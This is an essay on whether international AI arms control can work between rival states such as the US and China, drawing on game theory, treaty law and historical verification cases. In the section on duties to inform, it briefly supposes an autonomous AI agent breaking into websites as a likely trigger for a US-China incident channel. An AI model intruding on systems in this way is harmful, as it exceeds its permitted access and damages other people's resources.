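# Whether AI arms control can work between states that distrust each other

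## What AI arms control would limit, and what good faith means

AI arms control is the attempt to limit, by agreement between states, how armed forces develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed agreements to keep people in charge of nuclear launch decisions, ban some autonomous weapons, cap the training of the most powerful AI systems, and require countries to warn each other of accidents. Restraint by the United States, China and Russia would matter most, but these states trust each other least. Many people conclude that such agreements cannot work, because a treaty depends on the good faith of those who sign it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a milder claim, that the success of any arms control agreement depends on every participant's cooperation.

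The most widely used definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They defined it as all military cooperation between "potential enemies" that aims to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) sets this definition beside others from the same years. Robert Bowie's covered any agreement among several powers to regulate some part of their military capability, and Henry Kissinger's emphasized keeping retaliatory forces in balance. Schelling and Halperin built hostility into their definition, but they thought that enemies also have "strong elements of mutual interest", above all in avoiding a war that neither wants. Hostility alone therefore cannot rule out arms control, and a critic has to show that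 the shared interest is too small or the temptation to cheat too great.

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, which makes them slightly more frequent than wars between states. Her count includes terms that victors imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so it overstates how often rivals have agreed voluntarily.

### Good faith in law and in everyday speech

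In law, good faith is a duty that governs conduct. Article 26 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) makes every treaty in force binding on its parties and requires them to perform it in good faith. Salmon's commentary on that article, *1969 Vienna Convention* (2011), separates what states must perform (the treaty) from how they must perform it (in good faith). The International Court of Justice explained the duty of good faith in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, when it said that a treaty's purpose and the parties' intentions in concluding it should prevail over its literal application.

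Suppose a treaty capped the computation used to train any single AI model. A state that trained five models just under the cap and then merged them would comply with the treaty's wording but breach its duty of good faith. A government could resent the treaty, suspect its partners and look forward to leaving, and still meet its obligations as long as it honored the cap and its purpose.

People who say that arms control requires good faith usually mean the term in its everyday sense, a sincere intention to keep an agreement. The legal duty of good faith gives them only limited reassurance. Salmon observes that states normally honor their treaties, and that the few that repudiate one always claim that a condition that made it binding no longer holds. Governments evidently care about appearing to obey the law. But rivals fear secret cheating, which a state can do without repudiating the treaty.

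### Four meanings of ill intent

To say that a government is "not well intended" can mean four different things, and a remedy for one may be useless against another.

A state that joins an arms control treaty may be revisionist, meaning that it wants to change the existing international order, rather than a status quo state. Revisionist states do not necessarily cheat. In October 1870 Russia openly announced that it would no longer observe parts of the 1856 Treaty of Paris, which had barred it from keeping a war fleet in the Black Sea. The other powers protested, then accepted the change in a new protocol. Inspectors would not have helped, since Russia hid nothing. Keeping a revisionist state in a treaty depends instead on the balance of power and on terms that the state continues to prefer to the alternatives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the view that arms limits should preserve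 the military advantage of status quo powers, as when the United States and Britain imposed a ten-to-six ratio in naval strength on Japan between the world wars.

A government may also plan to cheat from the start. It might accept a cap on AI training while building a data center it never intends to declare. Generous terms don't prevent this, because the government will break those too. Under Article 49 of the Vienna Convention, a state that was tricked into a treaty by another state can invoke the fraud to invalidate its consent, but it has to discover the fraud first. The practical protection is monitoring, which means gathering information about what another state is doing, with or without its help.

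A government may also sign a treaty in good faith and later change its mind, or lose power to people who never agreed to it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) stresses that leaders cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path. The United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972 and gave notice of withdrawal in 2001, under a different president and in different circumstances. No inspection in 1972 could have revealed that it would withdraw. A long notice period helps, together with the ability to rebuild one's own forces before the notice runs out. Where a treaty has no withdrawal clause but its nature or the parties' intentions allow withdrawal, the Vienna Convention requires at least twelve months' notice.

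Finally, a state may be suspected of one of these things without being guilty of it. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's officials argued over whether the Soviet Union's new leaders really intended to accept limits on intermediate-range missiles. Vaynman thinks Soviet leaders were very likely asking similar questions about Reagan, who had called their country an "evil empire". The two sides signed a treaty on those missiles that December. An honest state under suspicion needs a way to prove its honesty, so inspection can help the inspected state too.

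Other governments can see what a state does but not why. An undeclared data center might result from planned deception, a new leadership's doubts about the agreement, or a ministry's failure to fill in a form, and a rival has to decide how to protect itself without knowing which.

### The security dilemma and two games

Suspicion can also grow between states that want only safety. In a security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they arm too. Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Germany had reason to worry whatever British ministers intended.

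*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* applies the idea to military AI, where the competition is over speed instead of ships. If one army lets machines decide faster than people can, its rival comes under pressure to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Both may end up in wars that their leaders cannot slow down or stop. The article rejects the phrase "arms race", which scholars usually reserve for abnormally fast growth in military spending. By its figures, AI research took about 0.7 percent of the American defense budget in 2020. But spending is a poor guide to this danger, since an army can hand decisions to software without buying many more weapons.

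Whether two states can escape a security dilemma depends partly on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Game theorists use two simple models for this. In the tables below, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 its worst, with country A's rank first and country B's second. The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

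If B holds back, A does better by arming (4 against 3). If B arms, A again does better by arming (2 against 1). The same reasoning applies to B, so both arm, although both would prefer mutual restraint. In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, one preference changes:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is now the best outcome for both. A still arms if it expects B to arm, but it has no reason to arm if it expects B to hold back. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

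The difference matters for good faith because in an assurance game the two sides need only confidence in each other to cooperate, whatever its source. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, confidence does not help, because certainty that B will hold back only makes it safer for A to cheat. The payoffs have to change, for instance because B would detect the cheating and respond. Jervis adds that repetition also helps, since in a game that goes on indefinitely each side would give up the power to cheat if the other did too.

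In an assurance game, the confidence a state needs before holding back depends on how much it would lose if cheated, which Jervis regards as the strongest driver of the security dilemma. When the ranks in the second table are treated as real quantities, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If A's payoff for being the only one to hold back falls from 1 to −10, the required confidence rises to about 92 percent, although A still likes mutual restraint best. Only states that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does.

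Officials do not always compare all four outcomes. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about rival railway projects near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and it recommended building. It left out the case in which neither built, so nobody can tell from it which of the two games the empires were playing.

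Writers on AI disagree about the same question. Most of their models concern superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race toward it as an assurance game, because a system that escapes control would ruin both the winner and the loser. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar result about artificial general intelligence, with illustrative payoffs of 5 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone.

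In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They then vary the gap between the two countries, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and the uncertainty about whether the system they are racing for can be built. If governments expect little enough harm from losing control, a race is the only stable outcome, especially when the countries are nearly level. These cases include the prisoner's dilemma. If governments expect more harm, the situation becomes an assurance game, and if they expect still more, each country stops voluntarily. Under some conditions, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

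In this model, governments act on the harm they perceive, and the argument for restraint depends on their believing that a loss of control would hurt the winner too. That is much harder to believe about a drone that picks its own targets, which mostly endangers the other side. Battlefield AI is therefore probably closer to the prisoner's dilemma than superintelligence is. Nuclear launch decisions look more like an assurance game, since neither side gains much from letting software start a nuclear war.

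### Three kinds of limit

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a general technology with many applications, only a few of them weapons. An agreement can hardly count AI the way it counts missiles. Proposals therefore limit how armed forces use AI, limit how powerful AI systems become, or require governments to share information with each other.

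Limits on use forbid certain ways of using a technology but leave the technology in place. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Xi and Donald Trump went further, at least in words. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose account appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), people should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work.

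The other main target of use limits is autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable ones and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the parties agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument, but did not settle whether it will be legally binding.

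Limits on capability apply earlier, to the making of powerful systems. Most of them limit compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers restrictions on the size of new training runs, from a mild slowdown to a complete stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence. The two countries would be the first members of its governing council. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, analyzes a plan from the AI Futures Project, a research group, in which the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 once AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. In Gan's model, both countries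 gain from the pause, but each still has a reason to advance in secret.

Capability limits also reach far beyond the armed forces because AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. The same training run can produce a model that helps with homework and with military targeting. A cap on training would restrict commercial companies first.

Duties to inform require a government to report certain events or declare what it has, but they don't restrict any weapon. After a summit in September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents,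 and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* wondered whether the text would define an "incident" and who would staff the channel on each side.

Declarations are more demanding. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, each side would declare its compute, and inspectors would then count the chips. Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control covers even the least demanding of these duties, because a government that learns in time that an intrusion was an accident has one less reason to treat it as an attack.

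## The view that arms control fails between hostile states

Schelling and Halperin valued arms control because enemies could practice it. The British-American strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that enemies are the one group for whom it cannot work. He called this the arms control paradox: the more strongly two countries are inclined to fight each other, the less they want to limit the weapons they would fight with. Agreements therefore come easily between friends, who do not need them, and fail between enemies, who do. (Amy J. Nelson uses the same phrase for a different problem, that uncertainty makes agreements both urgent and hard to reach.)

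Gray argued that states arm because they have a political quarrel, and that a treaty removing some of the weapons leaves the quarrel in place. He thought states would give up only weapons that matter little to that quarrel. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, quotes a later book in which Gray wrote that the antagonism behind the need for arms control is "the very reason why arms control must fail". In the foreword to her study, Keith Payne writes that governments can agree on limits only after hostility has eased and the drive for arms has then weakened, which would mean that treaties never cause relations to improve.

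Gray's ideas reached policymakers. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a research organization in Virginia, he is the only academic quoted in both the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review and the 2019 Missile Defense Review. Most recent restatements of his view come from the same institute, so they share a school of thought and many historical cases.

### Trachtenberg's three steps

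David Trachtenberg, the institute's vice president and a former Pentagon official, makes the clearest modern case for this view in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025). He writes that American officials hope arms control will bring "stability", by which they mean an order in which states settle disputes through law and institutions instead of force. China and Russia, he argues, want to end that order because the United States leads it. He cites a November 2024 speech in which Vladimir Putin described an "irreconcilable struggle" over a new world order. He also argues that China's nuclear buildup supports its effort to gain power at America's expense, so Beijing will not trade it for stability.

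If the rivals sign anyway, Trachtenberg argues, the law-abiding side keeps the limits and the other side exploits them. He says that Soviet leaders used negotiations to hold back American technology where their own lagged, and cheated knowing that the Americans would comply. His main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defenses against missiles. American officials expected the Soviet Union to see less need for offensive missiles if American cities stayed undefended. But the largest Soviet buildup of the missiles that threatened American forces came after the treaty.

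The last step in the argument concerns the response to violations. Trachtenberg blames a "systemic delay" in Washington's public criticism of Russian violations, and Dodge explains how such a delay arises. Elected leaders tie their reputations to the treaties they sign, and no government likes to tell voters that they have become less safe. Officials therefore play down the evidence, and people who keep raising it look like alarmists or enemies of peace, while the United States goes on observing the limits.

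Trachtenberg favors regular discussions with Moscow and Beijing but warns against turning them into negotiations, and he expects talks to expose more disagreements than they settle. In a longer version of the essay, he takes issue with Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Gottemoeller proposed a ten-year agreement that would keep those caps with Russia, make China's forces more predictable, and ban "uploading", which means adding warheads to existing missiles. She warned that if the United States uploaded, Russia might do the same. Trachtenberg replies that Russia may already have done so and that American restraint has never produced Russian restraint. The dispute is about why Russia arms. A limit on American weapons is useful if Russia is responding to those weapons, but not if it is arming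 to change the world order.

Dodge's study, which the institute published in August 2026, extends the case over a century and names five mistaken beliefs: that trade brings peace, that negotiating improves relations, that American weapons cause other countries' buildups, that rivals reason as Americans do, and that they will comply with what they sign. Unlike Gray's paradox, her conclusion leaves room for a reformed process to be useful. She wants a "red team" of critics to advise every American negotiation and look for these errors, and Congress to demand a list of likely violations and the consequences for each. Without such changes, she writes, the United States would be better off with no arms control.

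One of her examples also points to a different cause. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the 1990s, the Senate rejected it, and the country has refrained from nuclear tests ever since. Dodge says that Russia and China, which also signed, accepted no similar restraint and now have more capable warhead industries. But American leaders chose this restraint without a ratified treaty and could have ended it at any time, so signing fewer treaties would not necessarily have prevented it.

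### The argument applied to AI

Supporters of AI arms control also acknowledge the difficulty Gray described. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth observe that trust and coordination are hardest to achieve when states most need arms control, during war or intense military competition. They treat this as an obstacle that states sometimes overcome. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) explain what makes AI hard to control and propose steps to improve the odds of success.

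Hal Brands, a historian, drew a darker conclusion in an April 2023 column for Bloomberg Opinion. He gave four reasons why efforts to restrain military AI are "almost certain to fail":

- **Checking.** Washington and Moscow could verify early nuclear agreements by counting missile silos and bombers from satellites. Military uses of AI usually cannot be seen from space, and China, he says, has repeatedly cheated on other arms control commitments.
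- **Numbers.** The Cold War had two superpowers whose governments controlled their own nuclear industries. Dozens of countries are exploring military AI, and private companies do most of the research.
- **Advantage.** The superpowers began to accept limits in the 1970s, when one more missile no longer made much difference. Both the United States and China expect large rewards for whoever leads in AI.
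- **Politics.** The agreements of the 1970s belonged to a wider easing of tension, while the rivalry between the United States and China is getting worse.

Brands gives no example of Chinese cheating in the column, so his first reason rests mainly on how hard software is to observe. His reasons describe conditions that could change while the two countries remain rivals. He allows that the countries may someday find cooperation less risky than competition, but he did not think this would happen soon. Brands (2025), in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, still described AI as a contest in which the leading country tends to set the rules.

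Vice President J.D. Vance made a shorter version of the argument in 2025. Asked in an interview whether the United States would pause the development of advanced AI if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, call this the assurance dilemma, in which two rivals may both gain from an agreement but cannot tell whether the other will keep it. Vance's worry is narrower than Gray's. If the United States would pause once it was sure that China had, its preferences fit the assurance game, and better information could solve the problem. If it would race ahead in either case, China's conduct is only an excuse. Vance's answer does not show which is true.

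David Sacks, an AI adviser to Donald Trump, was more definite in September 2026. He said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He contrasted this with the Cold War, when the United States could check what the Soviet Union was doing. He therefore gives the old treaties more credit than Trachtenberg does, and his case against AI limits depends on a technical claim about inspection.

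Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Joe Biden, wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (May 2026) that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He bases this view on experience. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) reports his account of an earlier dialogue, in which American experts wanted to discuss safety and their Chinese counterparts wanted to discuss export controls on chips. But China may have raised export controls because it wanted them eased in return for cooperation on safety. McGuire recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure on exports, which makes sense only if pressure can change what Beijing is willing to accept.

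The institute's own application of this view to AI is the harshest. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and agencies will make American companies obey, and because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it gains when everyone else slows down. They add that inspectors would have nothing to count, since the same AI model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could find. (According to a footnote, Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this point, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.) They recommend that the United States deny chips and other inputs to its adversaries and develop its own AI as fast as possible.

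### The premises and how well they hold

Put together, these writers offer an argument with five premises:

1. The states that most need to limit each other's military AI have opposed political aims.
2. States with opposed aims have no common interest that an agreement could serve.
3. If they sign one anyway, the authoritarian side will cheat while the democratic side complies.
4. The democratic side will respond to the cheating too late.
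5. With AI, the cheating will be invisible and the reward for it large.

They conclude that AI arms control between hostile states is either impossible or harmful to the side that keeps its word.

Few people would deny that the aims of the United States, China and Russia conflict, over Taiwan and Ukraine for example. On AI, though, it is harder to argue that the United States merely wants to preserve the existing order. Dodge and Hochberg urge it to seek "asymmetric advantage" over China and to keep its lead for as long as it can. Competition is no easier to limit when both states want to pull ahead, but it does not show that only one side has bad intentions.

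The argument's weakest step is the inference that states with opposed aims have no common interests. Two heirs fighting over a house have opposed aims, but both lose if it burns down. Similarly, two governments can disagree about who should rule Taiwan and both want to avoid an accidental nuclear war. The prisoner's dilemma already includes both opposed and shared interests, since both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race.

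An agreement is pointless only if at least one state prefers the race itself. The table below shows such a case, again with 4 as the best outcome and country A's rank first. Country A has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma, but country B expects to gain from a race.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

B prefers the outcome where both arm, its second-best, to the one where both hold back, its third-best. It therefore refuses mutual restraint even if inspectors could prove that A was keeping its word, because it objects to the limit itself and not to the risk that A might cheat. Game theorists call preferences like B's "deadlock", and Gray's paradox is true in this situation.

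Such preferences depend on the weapon, the terms and the time, so general hostility between two states does not establish that either has them. A country that is behind in AI may reject a freeze on training because it would keep the country behind permanently, yet welcome a rule that keeps software away from nuclear launch. Brands's point about the 1970s fits this reading. Neither superpower had given up its aims, but each expected less benefit from building more missiles, so limits on them became more attractive.

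History contains many examples of the shared interests that Schelling and Halperin had in mind. The CNAS study says that a primary motive of the states that signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was to avoid a costly naval race. It also finds restraint between states at war. In the First World War, without any treaty or trust, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing captured soldiers who carried one. Fear of retaliation has likewise helped to limit the use of chemical weapons, even though the mere threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which restrict sight and breathing and make it harder to aim. A contributor to the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable (2022) sets Schelling and Halperin's aims beside Gray's aphorism that arms control works best when least needed, and notes that the value of Cold War arms control remains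 in dispute.

The parties to a treaty can want different things from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as purposes of negotiation, and shows that the Nixon administration combined several of them in the ABM Treaty. Trachtenberg may well be right that Soviet leaders never accepted the American theory of stability, but they could still sign as long as they preferred the treaty's terms to no treaty.

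The premise about cheating has better support. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles almost from the start, and Russia violated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But a list of violations cannot show how often authoritarian states cheat, because it omits the agreements they kept. The institute's writers also tend to treat a violated treaty as a failed one. According to the CNAS study, few arms control agreements have no violations at all, and a partly observed one can still reduce harm. A ban on chemical weapons that most states obey is worth having, but a cap on training runs that one rival secretly breaks might be worse than no cap if the cheater gains as much as Brands expects.

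Delay in responding to violations also counts against the view that good inspection is enough. Dodge and Hochberg stress that the victors of the First World War knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to act on them. Yet slow response is a fault in how governments manage treaties, and Dodge proposes to correct it with a red team and a list of planned consequences. She also wants the United States to rebuild its ability to produce nuclear warheads so that it can answer violations sooner. If these measures work, her argument supports better-prepared arms control. If democratic politics always defeats them, then arms control does fail between hostile states, but her evidence for that is a century of past failures, and she does not test the remedies.

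The policy that Dodge and Hochberg recommend is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI leaves nothing to inspect. They say that computing time, models and talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". But they also say that chips and the tools for making them pass through a few chokepoints controlled by the United States and its allies, and that Washington should use these to deny AI capability to China. A government that could track advanced chips well enough to keep them from a rival would already know much of what it needed to limit them by agreement. Dodge and Hochberg admit that the present controls leak, and cite a Singapore case in which prosecutors accused three men of lying about where servers with restricted chips were going. Such leaks weaken denial as well as arms control, though denial has the advantage of not requiring China's consent.

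### Whether agreements only record what both sides would do anyway

Sceptics respond to examples of successful restraint by arguing that states that sign an agreement and keep it already wanted to do what it requires. Dodge summarises Gray's view as being that arms control is "either impossible, or unimportant". Sibylle Bauer describes the same position as the belief that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible, but she thinks arms control remains useful, partly because it now includes softer measures such as exchanges of information.

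The record partly supports the reply. The CNAS study finds that many successful bans concern weapons of little military value. The ban on lasers that permanently blind people, for example, still allows lasers that temporarily dazzle them, so armies gave up very little. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but states that have them find them too useful to abandon.

But the reply is true only of some agreements. A treaty adds nothing if each state would show restraint regardless of what the other did. In an assurance game, an agreement can change what both states do without changing what either wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty can link one side's restraint to the other's by defining a violation and allowing the injured party to respond. Observers who look only at the outcome will see two states doing what they prefer, and may wrongly conclude that the treaty did nothing.

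The reply is also hard to test. If every successful agreement counts as proof that hostility had already eased, no case could count against the paradox. A fair test would need a measure of hostility that does not depend on whether the two sides signed. Brands provides part of such a measure when he notes that the treaties of the 1970s came during a broader easing of tension, which favors Gray. But the superpowers were hardly friendly, since they were still aiming thousands of nuclear weapons at each other.

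The sceptics' own complaints weaken the reply further. Trachtenberg objects to the ABM Treaty because it stopped the United States from building defenses that he thinks it needed. If so, the treaty did more than record what Washington would have done anyway. Sceptics cannot consistently argue that the same agreement had no effect and that it did harm by restraining one side.

The reply is strongest against the pledges that the United States and China have made about AI. When Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that people should control the decision to launch nuclear weapons, neither government had announced a plan to let software make it, so the statement may not have required either to give anything up. It could still matter if one military later came under pressure to automate the decision and feared that the other had already done so. A limit on training powerful models would be a much harder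 test, because companies in both countries are spending heavily on training that it would forbid.

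## The view that monitoring and self-interest can replace trust

Sceptics such as Gray and Trachtenberg expect a revisionist state to cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) accept that such a state would want to cheat, but argue that an agreement may still be possible. If one side can see cheating immediately and respond to it, they write, "there is no need for trust", and the other side's aims no longer matter.

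Coe and Vaynman's argument starts from the cost of weapons. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two hostile states that arm against each other often end up roughly where they began, but poorer, so they could agree not to arm and share the savings. Coe and Vaynman argue that such agreements are rare because a state that lets an enemy inspect its forces might give away military secrets. In their view, fear of secret cheating doesn't explain the rarity by itself, since a state can always prove its honesty by allowing inspection.

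### Schelling and Reagan

The idea is older than their model. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to reduce the advantage of striking first, to avoid a war started by a false alarm, and to keep other countries from drawing them into one. He wrote that this common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". He thought openly admitting distrust might help, because governments that pretend to trust each other may find it hard to see what they have in common. He suggested that ancient despots understood this better. They exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass and sometimes swapped spies, so that each would have reliable information about the other.

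When Schelling wrote, the superpowers had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty or any right of inspection. He thought the pause had probably held because each side expected the other to resume testing if it did so itself, and he called this expectation the main sanction behind any arms control agreement. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The United States responded as Schelling had described, but the threat of that response could not preserve the pause, because it does not deter a government that would rather both sides test than neither.

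Schelling also thought monitoring could be useful when neither side has promised anything. Suppose each side feels safe as long as the other has less than twice as many missiles. They can both stop at a modest level if they know each other's true numbers, but otherwise each has to build enough to feel safe against the largest arsenal the other might have.

Ronald Reagan gave the idea its slogan, the Russian maxim "trust, but verify". He quoted it when he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and Gorbachev complained that he repeated it at every meeting (Reagan Library, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987). The treaty's checks included inspectors from each country living in the other.

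Taken literally, the slogan "trust, but verify" means relying on trust as well as verification, and Reagan gave weight to both. In his farewell address (Reagan Library, 1989), he described Gorbachev as different from earlier Soviet leaders, but he made American cooperation conditional on Soviet behavior. If the Soviet Union stopped acting helpfully, he said, Americans should hold back at first, then "pull the plug" if it persisted. Coe and Vaynman's model shows when such a threat is enough on its own, regardless of what either side thinks of the other's leader.

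### The closed deal

In the model, state B may try to arm in secret, and state A watches it. They bargain over something both want, such as territory or influence, and in each period A offers B a share. In the simplest agreement, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, B gives A no access, and A relies on its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages. B promises not to arm, and in return A offers it a larger share than it could get by fighting. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends, and the two states go back to arming or fighting.

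A closed deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **δ** (delta) is the weight that the states put on the next period compared with the present one.
- **λ** (lambda) is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period.
- **τ** (tau) is the chance that A detects an attempt that fails.
- **S** is what the two states together save by having a deal, and so the most that A can offer B for keeping it.
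- **k** is what one attempt costs B.
- **W** is what B can get once it is armed.
- **V** is what B gets if the deal collapses.

The right side is B's temptation, which is the extra amount it would get if armed, multiplied by the chance of success, minus the cost of trying. The left side is what B puts at risk. B can lose the reward S if its attempt succeeds and A sees the new weapons, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. Coe and Vaynman assume that A always learns of a success, because B gains bargaining power from its weapons only by revealing them.

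Invented numbers can illustrate the condition. Suppose the disputed stake is worth 1 in each period and δ is 0.95, so its total discounted value is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20. A war or an arms race would leave A with 11 and B with 8, destroying 1 of the 20, so S is 1 and V is 8. If B manages to arm, it can get 14. Each attempt reduces its payoff by 0.05 and has a 10 percent chance of success.

B's temptation is 0.95 × 0.1 × (14 − 8) − 0.05, or 0.52, and it puts 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 1 at risk. The two are equal when τ is about 0.50, so A has to detect at least half of the failed attempts in each period. If A detects only half, it must give B the entire saving and does no better than it would in a conflict. Better monitoring lets A keep more of the saving. If A could detect 80 percent of failed attempts, B would comply in return for about two-thirds of it.

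The next table changes the weapon and leaves the other numbers alone.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (λ) | What B gets once armed (W) | Detection A needs (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 16 | 0.72 |
| 0.15 | 14 | 0.82 |
| 0.20 | 14 | more than 1 (impossible) |

If the chance of success rises from 10 to 15 percent, the required detection rises from 0.50 to 0.82. A technology that a state can acquire quickly and that gives it a decisive advantage therefore needs far better monitoring than a slow or marginal one. Coe and Vaynman argue that a country with an advanced nuclear industry needs closer monitoring than a beginner because its secret program would succeed sooner. They also argue that a ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred because the first few bombs change the balance of power most. Schelling had similarly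 argued that cheating matters more when there are few arms.

The impossible case in the last row describes a state that checks too seldom for the speed of the technology. Coe and Vaynman assume that each period is short, so that B can't get far before A has a chance to react. If A checks twice as often, a 20 percent chance of success over the whole period becomes about 10.6 percent in each half. If the cost of trying is split as well, detecting about 56 percent of the failed attempts in each half is enough. Checking more often helps only if A can also act on what it finds before B succeeds.

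### Warships, aircraft and Iraq

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit weapons where it suited them. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships but did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so Britain's Admiralty expected to learn of any new one before long. In the model's terms, λ was low and τ was high.

Aircraft and armies were harder to limit than large warships. Britain worried that France could quickly draft skilled mechanics into its air force, and that factories making civilian planes could switch to bombers. The powers discussed limits on air and land forces but agreed on none. The naval treaties held back spending on large warships for more than a decade, until political changes in Germany and Japan led both to abandon them even though monitoring was good.

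Coe and Vaynman find a similar contrast in the Cold War. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which had made missile silos much easier to count. Their evidence cannot completely separate the effect of satellites from that of the easing of tension that Brands emphasizes, because both developed at about the same time.

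Weak monitoring also hurts a state that has stopped cheating, because a rival that would miss most cheating learns very little from finding none. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq kept hiding parts of its weapons programs, and inspectors learned of them only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996, but in 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that they were continuing. The agencies relied almost entirely on presumption, since a country so good at concealment would not be expected to leave traces.

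Coe and Vaynman expect cyberweapons to be harder to limit with a closed deal than warships with a similar effect, because a warship is large and looks nothing like a civilian ship. Most military AI is closer to a cyberweapon in this respect, but the data centers that train the largest models are closer to a warship.

### Two states that can both cheat

The basic model has only one possible cheater, which fits Iraq better than the United States and China. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends it to two states that can both arm. The main results still hold, but the conditions for a deal are harder to meet because the saving from a single deal has to outweigh both states' temptations to cheat.

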